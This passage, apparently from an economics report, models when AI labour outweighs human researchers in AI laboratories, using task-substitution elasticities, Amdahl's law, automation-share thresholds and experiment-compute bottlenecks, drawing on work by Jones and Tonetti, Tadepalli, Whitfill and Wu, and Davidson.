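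Large stocks of AI workers drive down the elasticity of output with respect to those workers, an effect that World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls "endogenous dampening." Charles Jones gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and a faster computer doesn't help with those decisions.

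AI can fail the marginal test in this way without having become less useful. With AI labour at 100 times human labour, this laboratory would lose over 95% of its research effort if it lost AI. But another tenfold increase in AI labour would raise research effort only from 21.6 to 24.6 times the human level. Teaching AI half of the remaining human tasks, which takes $f$ from 80% to 90%, would instead raise it to 55 times the human level.

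*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, notes that when tasks are complements, automating the final ones is worth substantially more than automating earlier ones. In the same laboratory of 1,000 people, going from 50% to 51% automation would add research effort equivalent to about 160 people, while going from 90% to 91% would add the equivalent of about 5,800.

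### The ceiling set by the human tasks

If AI labour becomes unlimited, σ determines whether research effort does too. When σ is below 1, the power $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative, so $T_C$ shrinks to zero as $C$ grows. Only the human term is left:

$$\bar{R} = \left[(1-f)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = L\,(1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Tadepalli proves that research effort cannot exceed this ceiling. The ceiling depends on the number of people, the share of tasks only they can do, and σ, but not on the number of chips.

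| Automated share | Ceiling at σ near 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

The figures are multiples of the research effort that people would supply alone. Not all of them matter in practice, because research effort also cannot exceed the total supply of labour, $L+C$. If AI labour is 100 times human labour, that total is 101. At 99% automation, the supply of AI labour therefore limits research effort long before the ceiling does, unless σ is near zero. At 50% automation, a σ of 0.9 would put the ceiling above 1,000, far more than a laboratory with that much AI labour could reach.

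Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), call tasks that are hard to substitute "weak links". If a company had infinite output of every task but one, its total output would equal its output of that one task. They calculated that the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) between 1950 and 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines, labour and other productivity improved at their historical rates.

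That suggests the ceiling matters in practice, but the calculation assumes σ is below 1, and the pair used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year. They call this measurement heroic. The calculation also covers a whole economy over seven decades, which may make it a poor guide to a few AI laboratories.

### Amdahl's law as the extreme case

As σ approaches 0, the exponent in the ceiling becomes 1 and the ceiling becomes $L/(1-f)$. This is the limit in Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a system becomes when one part of it speeds up. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

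$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

This can never exceed $1/(1-f)$, however large $s$ is. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to a research project in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those steps a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

Benjamin Jones instead places Amdahl's law at a σ of 0.5, because the law takes a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. (He also uses the letter θ, but for the power $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, so his θ of −1 is a σ of 0.5.) The two placements are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether people can change tasks. If people must stay on their old tasks, a σ of 0.5 gives exactly Amdahl's formula, with a limit of $1/(1-f)$. If they can move to the tasks AI cannot do, as *GATE* assumes by default, the same limit appears at a σ of 0, and a σ of 0.5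 gives the square of that limit. At 50% automation and a σ of 0.5, the limit is 2 if people stay on their old tasks and 4 if they can move.

People who use Amdahl's law to argue against fast AI progress are therefore often assuming that bottlenecks exist and also that either no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another or nobody changes jobs. If tasks are moderately complementary and staff can move between them, 90% automation allows up to a hundredfold increase in research effort, rather than a tenfold one.

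The forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* raises the possibility that the law could imply faster progress. One commenter replies that the law can't be reversed, since a chain is never as strong as its strongest link. The commenter suggests reading the milestones in *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, as statements about the weakest relevant ability. A "superhuman coder" has to beat all research engineers at every engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. On that reading, bottlenecks within engineering affect when AI reaches the milestone, but none remain once it does.

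Benjamin Jones's calculations show how plentiful AI labour and a higher automated share work together. He starts from research in which machines already do half of the tasks and take a third of the budget, with σ at 0.5. Making machines infinitely productive at their present tasks would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. If machines also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, the factor could reach 4, and if they took over 90% of those tasks, it could reach 225.

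A tenfold increase is impossible until machines take over about half of the human tasks, however capable the machines are. Beyond that point, a little more automation greatly reduces how productive they must be, from about a hundred times their current productivity at 60% of tasks to about ten times at 80%.

### The growth and doubling tests

For any σ, growth in AI labour adds $\eta\,g_C$ to the growth of research effort and growth in human labour adds $(1-\eta)\,g_L$, so AI passes the growth test when η exceeds $g_L/(g_L+g_C)$. With the growth rates used earlier (2.11 log points a year for AI labour and 0.86 for human labour), η has to exceed 29%. Under Cobb-Douglas that is also the threshold for $f$. In general, the threshold is

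$$f = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{g_C}{g_L}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\dfrac{C}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)}}$$

With AI labour at 100 times human labour, the growth test's threshold is about 78% if σ is 0.61 and 86% if it is 0.5. The fast growth of AI labour makes this threshold only five to eight percentage points lower than the marginal test's, a much smaller gap than under Cobb-Douglas.

That growth also raises the threshold. At these rates, the ratio of AI labour to human labour grows about 3.5-fold each year. If the ratio starts at 100 and σ is 0.61, the growth test's threshold would rise from 78% to 85% within a year, and the marginal test's from 86% to 91%. A laboratory that passes the growth test could therefore fail it within a year if it automates no further tasks.

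Under Cobb-Douglas, growth like that implied by OpenAI's sudden hundredfold shift of chips towards AI labour lowered the threshold to 7%. But if σ is 0.5 and AI labour starts at 100 times human labour, the same growth lowers the threshold only from 86% to 73% at first. By the end of the half year, AI labour would be about 19,000 times human labour and the threshold would have risen to 97%.

For the doubling test, research effort has to reach $2L$. When σ is 0.5 and AI labour is 100 times human labour, this requires

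$$\frac{f^2}{100} + (1-f)^2 \leq \frac{1}{2}$$

which holds from an $f$ of about 29%. At a σ of 0.61 the threshold is about 24%. Both are roughly three times the Cobb-Douglas figure of 9%, but they are still far below the thresholds for the other two tests.

| σ | Marginal test | Growth test | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 86% | 29% |
| 0.61 | 86% | 78% | 24% |
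| 1 | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The doubling threshold also becomes much less sensitive to the amount of AI labour, which is helpful because nobody has measured that amount well. Setting the ceiling equal to $2L$ gives the lowest automated share at which even unlimited AI labour could double research effort:

$$f = 1-2^{-(1-\sigma)}$$

At a σ of 0.5 this doubling threshold is 29.3%, almost the same as with AI labour at 100 times human labour. It rises only to 30% with AI labour at ten times human labour. Most of the doubling comes from people moving to the human tasks and from the automated tasks holding back progress less, and that much AI labour is enough for both. The reverse was true under Cobb-Douglas, where the marginal threshold did not depend on the ratio of AI to human labour and the doubling threshold fell steadily as AI labour grew.

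Complementarity therefore widens the gap between AI making a big difference and AI becoming the main input. With σ at 0.5 and AI labour at 100 times human labour, AI doubles research effort at 29% automation but passes the marginal test only at 91%, when research effort is about 60 times what humans would supply alone. Between those two levels, 1% more human labour would still help more than 1% more AI labour, so a company could truthfully report that its researchers were its main constraint even after AI had multiplied its research effort many times.

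## Evidence on how well one research task substitutes for another

Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli writes that "No estimate of σ exists" and, like other modellers, borrows a value from studies of whole economies. Tadepalli allows σ to range from 0 to 0.83, which moves the marginal test's threshold from 99% to 69% when AI labour is 100 times human labour. It therefore matters where the borrowed values come from and whether they apply to a research laboratory.

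### Substitution between tasks, and between capital and labour

Economists have many estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is the percentage by which companies increase their machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. The σ in the task models is narrower, because it concerns substitution between tasks, whether people or machines do them.

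In the model that Jones and Tonetti use, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks, σ, as long as the set of automated tasks stays fixed. This is because grouping the machine tasks and the human tasks gives a CES function of capital and labour with the same σ. But when labour gets more expensive, companies also automate more tasks. Estimates based on total capital and total labour include this extra substitution, so they should be higher than σ.

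Suppose machines do 50 of 100 equally important tasks, people do the other 50, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Wages then rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If people and machines keep the same tasks, the number of machines per worker rises by about 5%. If companies also automate one of the 50 human tasks, the number of machines per worker rises by about 9%, and an economist who sees only the total numbers of machines and workers will estimate an elasticity of about 0.9.

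The CES thresholds take $f$ as given, so they depend on the elasticity between tasks, σ. A laboratory with plentiful AI labour also has little scope to shift more tasks from people to AI when AI labour gets cheaper, because its AI already does every task it can. Capital-labour estimates include this kind of shift, so they would be an upper limit for σ if AI research were like the rest of the economy.

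### How Jones and Tonetti arrive at 0.5

Jones and Tonetti use a baseline of σ = 0.5, a common choice in research on automation. They note that surveys of capital-labour estimates typically find a median around 0.5, that Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and that Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5. Since all of these estimates should exceed σ, they conclude that σ is 0.5 or lower.

Jones and Tonetti also look at what businesses pay for computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become vastly cheaper. The share of US private business income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. If tasks substituted easily for one another, that share should have grown as computers got cheaper. Computers also took on more tasks during those years, which by itself would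 have raised their share. The fall is good evidence that σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole, although Jones and Tonetti don't use it to estimate a value.

Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting covers private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. One of the four is publishing, which includes software. All the data come from official statistics except the automated share of tasks. To estimate that share, they asked ChatGPT to act as a specialist historian, list 150 tasks for each industry, and label each one as automated or not in each sample year, according to their slides for a talk on the work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). By this measure, companies automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 3.2% in software publishing.

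The pair find that machines improved much faster than people did, by at least 6 percentage points a year in private business and 7 in software publishing. Automating a task adds nothing at first, because companies switch when the machine and the worker cost the same, but the gain grows as the machine keeps improving. The thought experiment behind the 87% figure given earlier freezes automation at its 1950 level. In their January 2026 draft, where they warn that the numbers are likely to change, this eliminates 134% of private business's productivity growth, meaning that productivity would have fallen. For software publishing, freezing automation in 1987 eliminates 95%.

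These results can't serve as evidence for a σ of 0.5, because Jones and Tonetti assume that value to get them. Other values give very different answers:

| σ | Growth lost, private business | Growth lost, software publishing | Other growth per year, private business | Other growth per year, software publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 16% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 42% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
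| 0.5 | 134% | 95% | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| 0.75 | 284% | 254% | −4.3% | −8.1% |

The losses are minimums. "Other growth" is the most that people getting better at their tasks, together with every remaining source apart from better machines, could have added. Jones and Tonetti calculate it as

$$a - \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $a$ is the growth of productivity that works as if there were more workers, and $x$ is the fraction of remaining human tasks that companies automate each year. The second term is the gain from concentrating people on fewer tasks. It is also the rate at which the ceiling set by the human tasks rises, and it gets larger as σ approaches 1.

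The last row offers an indirect check on σ. If σ were 0.75, productivity in software publishing, leaving aside better machines, would have fallen by at least 8.1% a year for three decades, which is very hard to believe. So a σ that high looks wrong, provided the automation rates ChatGPT reported are right. But if companies automated tasks at half those rates, a σ of 0.75 would give the same "other growth" as a σ of 0.5 gives at the reported rates.

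### The values in models of AI

Epoch AI's default elasticity of 0.61 in *GATE* is based on a 2019 study by Knoblach and colleagues, who put the long-run elasticity for the aggregate economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI converted each elasticity $\sigma$ to the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ and took the midpoint. The exact midpoint is −0.69, but Epoch AI gives it as roughly −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.61. Averaging the two elasticities directly would have given 0.66.

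*GATE* uses a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Epoch AI chose the upper limit so that tasks would always be complements, and it is below the 0.87 in the study behind the default. The limit is therefore a modelling choice and is not evidence against higher values. Tadepalli uses the same limit.

Tadepalli reports that Korinek and Suh used an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in a 2024 model of the transition to artificial general intelligence. Tom Davidson had used 0.67 in a 2023 model that used growth in computing power to forecast how fast AI would advance. Both values, like the one in *GATE*, draw on economy-wide estimates of how well capital and labour substitute for each other.

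These models all rely on the same kind of data, and none uses observations of AI research, so their agreement is weak evidence. The only estimates from AI research are for the trade-off between labour and experiment compute, rather than between one research task and another. If Jones and Tonetti are right that capital-labour estimates exceed σ, models that adopt those estimates unadjusted set σ too high, even for the economy as a whole.

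The exact value of σ may matter little for whether software progress becomes self-sustaining, but it matters far more for the thresholds at which AI outweighs people. In Tadepalli's simulations of self-sustaining progress, learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty, though σ never exceeds 0.83 in those simulations.

### Chains of AI-executed steps

The CES function ignores the order of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models production as a sequence of steps, all of which a company must complete to produce anything. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, called a chain, with a person checking only the last one.

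Having AI complete a chain of steps before a researcher checks the result saves checking time, but one failed step ruins the whole attempt. Suppose AI prepares the data for an experiment, runs the analysis and drafts a summary, and each attempt, whether at one step or all three, takes a researcher ten minutes of instructions and checking. If AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, handling the steps separately takes the researcher 33 minutes on average, including repeats. A chain of all three succeeds 73% of the time and takes about 14 minutes on average. If AI succeeds at each step only half the time, the chain takes 80 minutes on average, compared with 60 for separate steps.

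The best way to do one step therefore depends on the steps around it. AI may take over a step that a person would do better in isolation, because giving it to the person would break the chain and add another check. Small improvements in AI can also have large effects. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, raising AI's success rate on a step of standard difficulty from 25% to 77% cuts the production cost from 18 to about 12.5. Raising it from 77% to 100% cuts the cost to 2, because the company can then chain both steps together and have one low-skilled worker supervise them.

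Inside one company, this kind of production has a σ of 0, because once the company has settled on its chains and jobs, it needs manual work and AI supervision in fixed proportions. Substitution appears only in the total across many companies. Demirer and colleagues assume that AI works better in some companies than in others. If supervising AI becomes more expensive, the companies where it works badly become unprofitable and stop producing. The rest need less supervision per unit of output, so the economy uses less supervision relative to manual work even though no company has changed its methods. With the right distribution of AI quality across companies, the totals follow a CES function exactly.

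This shows where a CES function could come from, but it doesn't measure σ. Demirer and colleagues choose a σ below 1 and then work out which spread of AI quality would produce it. Also, both kinds of labour in their function are human, since one is manual work and the other is supervising AI. A similar mechanism might still operate in an AI laboratory, with projects in place of companies. Even if every team worked in fixed proportions, the laboratory could move resources to the projects where AI works best, which would raise the laboratory's overall σ above 0.

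Their data support the idea of chains. They combined a US database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations with records of which tasks people gave to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They then had another model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. The tasks people gave to AI tended to be next to each other in this order. Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for fewer of those tasks when they were more scattered. People were also more likely to give similar tasks to AI in occupations where AI did the neighbouring tasks.

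The order of the tasks is a language model's guess, although the main results held up when Demirer and colleagues asked for it in ten other ways. The records cover only Claude, and the researchers don't claim to show causation. If AI research works the same way, two laboratories that automate the same share of tasks could benefit quite differently from AI. A laboratory whose human tasks come in one block would gain more than one where people have to step in after every second task.

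### Essential steps and changing methods

Much of the case for a σ below 1 is that research has steps nobody can skip. Jones and Tonetti give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where a faulty seal destroyed the shuttle no matter how well everything else worked. Similarly, an AI team can write flawless training code and learn nothing from the result if nobody notices that the test questions were in the training data.

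This argument rules out a σ above 1, but σ could still be 0.9 or exactly 1. Tasks are also essential under Cobb-Douglas, where σ is 1, because output is zero if any input is zero. For σ to be below 1, there must also be a limit to how much doing more of one task can compensate for a fixed amount of another. That is convincing for checking the test data, since no amount of extra code helps with a contaminated test. It is less convincing for choosing experiments, where brute force can partly replace careful choice.

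Laboratories can also change what kind of research they do. If AI makes code nearly free while human judgement stays scarce, managers have a reason to favour projects that need a lot of code and little judgement. For example, a laboratory might run automated searches over thousands of training settings instead of having researchers compare a few by hand. Such changes take time. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which jobs and skills are fixed, from a long run, in which companies redesign both. The value of σ could be near 0 in the week after a new model arrives and much higher over the following three years.

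How much this affects the thresholds depends on what counts as a new method. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and let people or machines do each one by different procedures. Tilling the soil is one task in their model, whether a farmer uses hand tools, an ox and plough, or a GPS-guided tractor. Under this approach, a new method that lets AI do a human task raises $f$ and leaves σ unchanged. A forecaster who uses a high long-run σ and also raises $f$ as methods change would double-count part of the adaptation.

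If a threshold is stated as the share of tasks automated, it is more consistent to use an elasticity of substitution (σ) that excludes changes in who does each task. Economy-wide data suggest 0.5 is a reasonable value, but applying it to AI laboratories is still a guess.

### What a laboratory could measure

A laboratory could estimate σ from how its teams respond when one task becomes cheaper:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\log(X_1/X_2)}{\Delta\log(p_2/p_1)}$$

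Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the amounts of two tasks that the teams do, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the costs of those tasks. If the cost of coding halves relative to the cost of reviewing results, and teams then do 41% more coding for each review, σ is 0.5. If they instead do twice as much coding for each review, σ is 1.

The laboratory would have to count completed pieces of work, since cheap AI may just write longer programs. It would also have to keep $f$ fixed, so a price cut on an existing model would be a better test than the release of a new one.

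An experiment would be better still. The laboratory could give randomly chosen teams ten times as much AI labour, with the same models and the same staff. If $f$ is 50% and AI labour starts at ten times human labour, the CES function predicts very different results depending on σ:

| σ | Rise in research effort from ten times more AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.61 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 154% |
| 1 | 216% |

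Even a crude measure of research effort could distinguish the first two rows from the last two. The teams would need enough experiment compute to use the extra labour, because a shortage of chips would look like a low σ. Repeating the measurement after a month and again after a year would show how much σ rises as teams change their methods.

Laboratories may already have some of the records needed to estimate σ. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI has taken over each one, but has published only the totals. Combining these records with monthly data on the cost and quantity of each kind of task would make it possible to estimate σ. A simpler sign would be a growing backlog of finished AI work awaiting human review, which would suggest that extra AI labour was doing little to make up for the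 shortage of reviewers.

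## Experiment compute as a third input

The thresholds so far compare AI labour with human labour and leave out the compute used to run experiments. A laboratory could have all the coders and reviewers it wants and still wait weeks for a trial training run to finish. Including experiment compute barely changes the point at which AI labour outweighs human labour, but it limits the share of software progress that AI labour can account for, even at full automation.

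### A second layer

Call experiment compute $E$ and combine it with research effort into a total research input, $Z$. The simplest version is again a Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Z = R^{w}E^{1-w}$$

Research effort $R$ still comes from $L$ and $C$ by the earlier formulas, and $Z$ replaces it in the equation for software progress. The exponent $w$ is labour's weight, the percentage by which 1% more research effort raises $Z$. Since 1% more AI labour raises research effort by η percent, it raises $Z$ by $w\eta$ percent. The three inputs therefore have these elasticities:

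$$\text{AI labour: } w\eta \qquad \text{human labour: } w(1-\eta) \qquad \text{experiment compute: } 1-w$$

Suppose $w$ is one third and σ between tasks is 1, so that η equals $f$.

| Automated share | AI labour | Human labour | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 80% | 27% | 7% | 67% |
| 100% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

AI labour still equals human labour at 50% automation, but it never exceeds 33% of the total. Even at full automation, 1% more experiment compute would increase progress twice as much as 1% more AI labour. AI labour can exceed half of the total only if $w$ is above one half and η is above $1/(2w)$, which is 83% for a $w$ of 0.6.

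Experiment compute multiplies the work of both people and AI, so it does not change the balance between them. This assumes that both use compute equally well. If AI researchers launched many more useless training runs than people do, a single $R$ could not represent the difference.

The doubling test becomes much harder to pass if it requires doubling total research input, $Z$, with the same number of experiment chips. With $w$ at one third, research effort has to rise eightfold to double $Z$. When AI labour is 100 times human labour, the automation required rises from 9% to 32% under Cobb-Douglas, and from 29% to 65% if σ between tasks is 0.5.

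AI labour can pass the growth test against people at 29% automation, but it may still add less to growth in $Z$ than experiment compute does, even at full automation. If experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate used earlier for all AI chips, it adds 0.79 log points a year to $Z$. AI labour, growing by 2.11 log points a year, adds 0.70 at full automation and less before that.

### What counts as an AI input

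One could object that experiment compute is itself an AI input, since it consists of chips training AI models. Counting both uses of chips together gives non-human inputs a weight of $1-w(1-\eta)$. If $w$ is one third, that weight is 67% before any research is automated, so under this definition AI inputs outweigh human inputs without any automation.

Counting experiment compute as an AI input makes the question trivial. Experiment compute was already essential when people chose every experiment and wrote every line of code, so we can't tell from its weight whether AI has taken over their work. The term "AI inputs" is more useful if it covers only AI labour, with experiment compute counted as a third input.

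The two uses of chips do compete, however, because the same chip can run an AI researcher or a trial training run. A company that wants the most progress from a fixed stock of research chips should divide them in proportion to the two elasticities. The fraction that goes to AI researchers is then

$$\frac{w\eta}{w\eta + 1 - w}$$

With $w$ at one third, this share is 5% when η is 10%, 20% when η is 50%, and 33% at full automation, so a fully automated laboratory would still use two thirds of its research chips for experiments.

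### What laboratories spend on staff and chips

The value of one third for $w$ comes from spending data, which can be used to infer elasticities if companies minimize costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Epoch AI has newer figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are based on press reports.

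| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at most 41% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |

The staff figures overstate research labour because they include people who do no research, and Anthropic's also includes other costs. But R&D compute overstates experiment compute too, because it includes the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts those runs at 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with the 10% already given for OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models the companies never released. Excluding the final runs raises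 the staff share to about 30% at MiniMax and 31% at Z.ai, close to the older estimate.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. This figure includes both experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, so some of the growth may be spending on AI labour.

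Spending may also understate how much experiment compute matters. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says it is short of compute. A company that can't get all the chips it wants at the market price would gain more from an additional chip than the chip costs. In that case, compute's elasticity exceeds its share of spending, and $w$ is below one third.

### Two estimates of substitutability

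The Cobb-Douglas version keeps $w$ constant however much research effort grows. In general, labour's weight depends on how easily research effort can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. This elasticity of substitution, $\sigma_E$, is separate from the σ between research tasks. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 to 2024).

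Like the earlier method for coding and reviewing, theirs infers $\sigma_E$ from prices, in this case from how compute per employee responds to wages relative to the price of compute:

$$\ln\left(\frac{E}{L}\right) = \sigma_E \ln\left(\frac{p_L}{p_E}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here $p_L$ is the wage and $p_E$ is the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu let each company have its own constant and assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

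With raw computing power as the second input, they estimated $\sigma_E$ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models:

$$\text{near-frontier experiments} = x\,\frac{E}{T}$$

where $T$ is the computing power for training and $x$ measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of full size is informative enough, $x$ is 1,000. This specification gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

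Both results come from the same history. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something whose relative price is rising, they must find it hard to replace.

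The data are too weak to choose between the two. The headcounts cover all staff. DeepMind's wages for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018 come from company accounts, but most of the others come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The largest gap is in research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending has about nine times as much outside final training runs as on them, though the two sources may define training differently. The estimates would be biased if the ratio changed, but not if the error in it were constant.

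This assumption weakens the second specification most. If $E$ is always a third of $T$, the number of near-frontier experiments per unit of $x$ never changes, so the regression estimates the response to an input that is constant by construction. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so explaining 98% of the variation is not evidence for the specification.

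They repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Variation | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. Both 0.89 and 1.49 are within about one standard error of 1, the Cobb-Douglas value. The finding that labour and compute are substitutes therefore depends on how one prices compute and which years one includes.

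Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which specification is correct. The raw version has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs.

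The disagreement has large consequences. The next table starts from a $w$ of one third and raises research effort tenfold with the same experiment chips:

| $\sigma_E$ | Rise in total research input | Labour's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 5% |
| 0.9 | 2.0-fold | 28% |
| 1 | 2.2-fold | 33% |
| 2.58 | 3.2-fold | 67% |

If $\sigma_E$ is 2.58, a fully automated laboratory would pass the marginal test against all other inputs once research effort had roughly tripled relative to experiment compute. If $\sigma_E$ is 1 or below, it would never pass.

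### Whether compute will hold back automated research

The argument that experiment compute will limit software progress is that researchers can't tell by thought alone which methods work, so they have to train models to find out. Automated researchers could remove the waste from existing experiments, but after that they would have to run more experiments, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow.

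*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This is further evidence that small experiments are a poor replacement for large ones.

Economists can turn the bottleneck into a number. When $\sigma_E$ is below 1, unlimited labour working with today's chips can speed up progress by at most a factor of

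$$(1-w)^{-\frac{\sigma_E}{1-\sigma_E}}$$

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates this limit with equal weights for labour and compute. The last column below instead uses the compute weight of two thirds that the spending data suggest.

| $\sigma_E$ | Limit with equal weights | Limit with a compute weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
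| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | none | none |

The table's value of 0.71 is close to an estimate for US manufacturing, which Epoch AI had used to argue that a software-driven acceleration would soon end. Davidson puts economists' estimates between about 0.45 and 0.87, so with his equal weights the limit would be between 2 and 100.

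Davidson thinks these estimates set $\sigma_E$ too low for AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Davidson is right that factory data don't measure the effect of talent.

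One of his more specific replies is that a laboratory with abundant labour and few chips could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this raises $x$. If AI researchers raised $x$ from 100 to 1,000, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. Josephson's finding is the main reason to doubt that they could do this, because the improvements that matter most may not show up in small runs.

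A laboratory could also choose its experiments better and stop failing ones early. Companies that follow the leaders offer a rough test of how much this helps, because they can learn from rivals which ideas worked. They should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu find this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. If one family of video models is excluded, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, little more than OpenAI's. The test is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

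More efficient algorithms are the third way around the shortage. If better algorithms halve the compute a training run needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Effective experiment compute would then grow with software, and no essential input would stay fixed. This works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. If researchers always need to test at the frontier, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because better algorithms make the frontier model and the experiments more powerful in the same proportion.

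Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is a good argument against a $\sigma_E$ near zero, but a weaker one against 0.5 or 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up part of the loss. Growing training runs may also have produced some of the measured progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. Steady progress while training runs grew is therefore limited evidence about progress on a fixed stock of chips.

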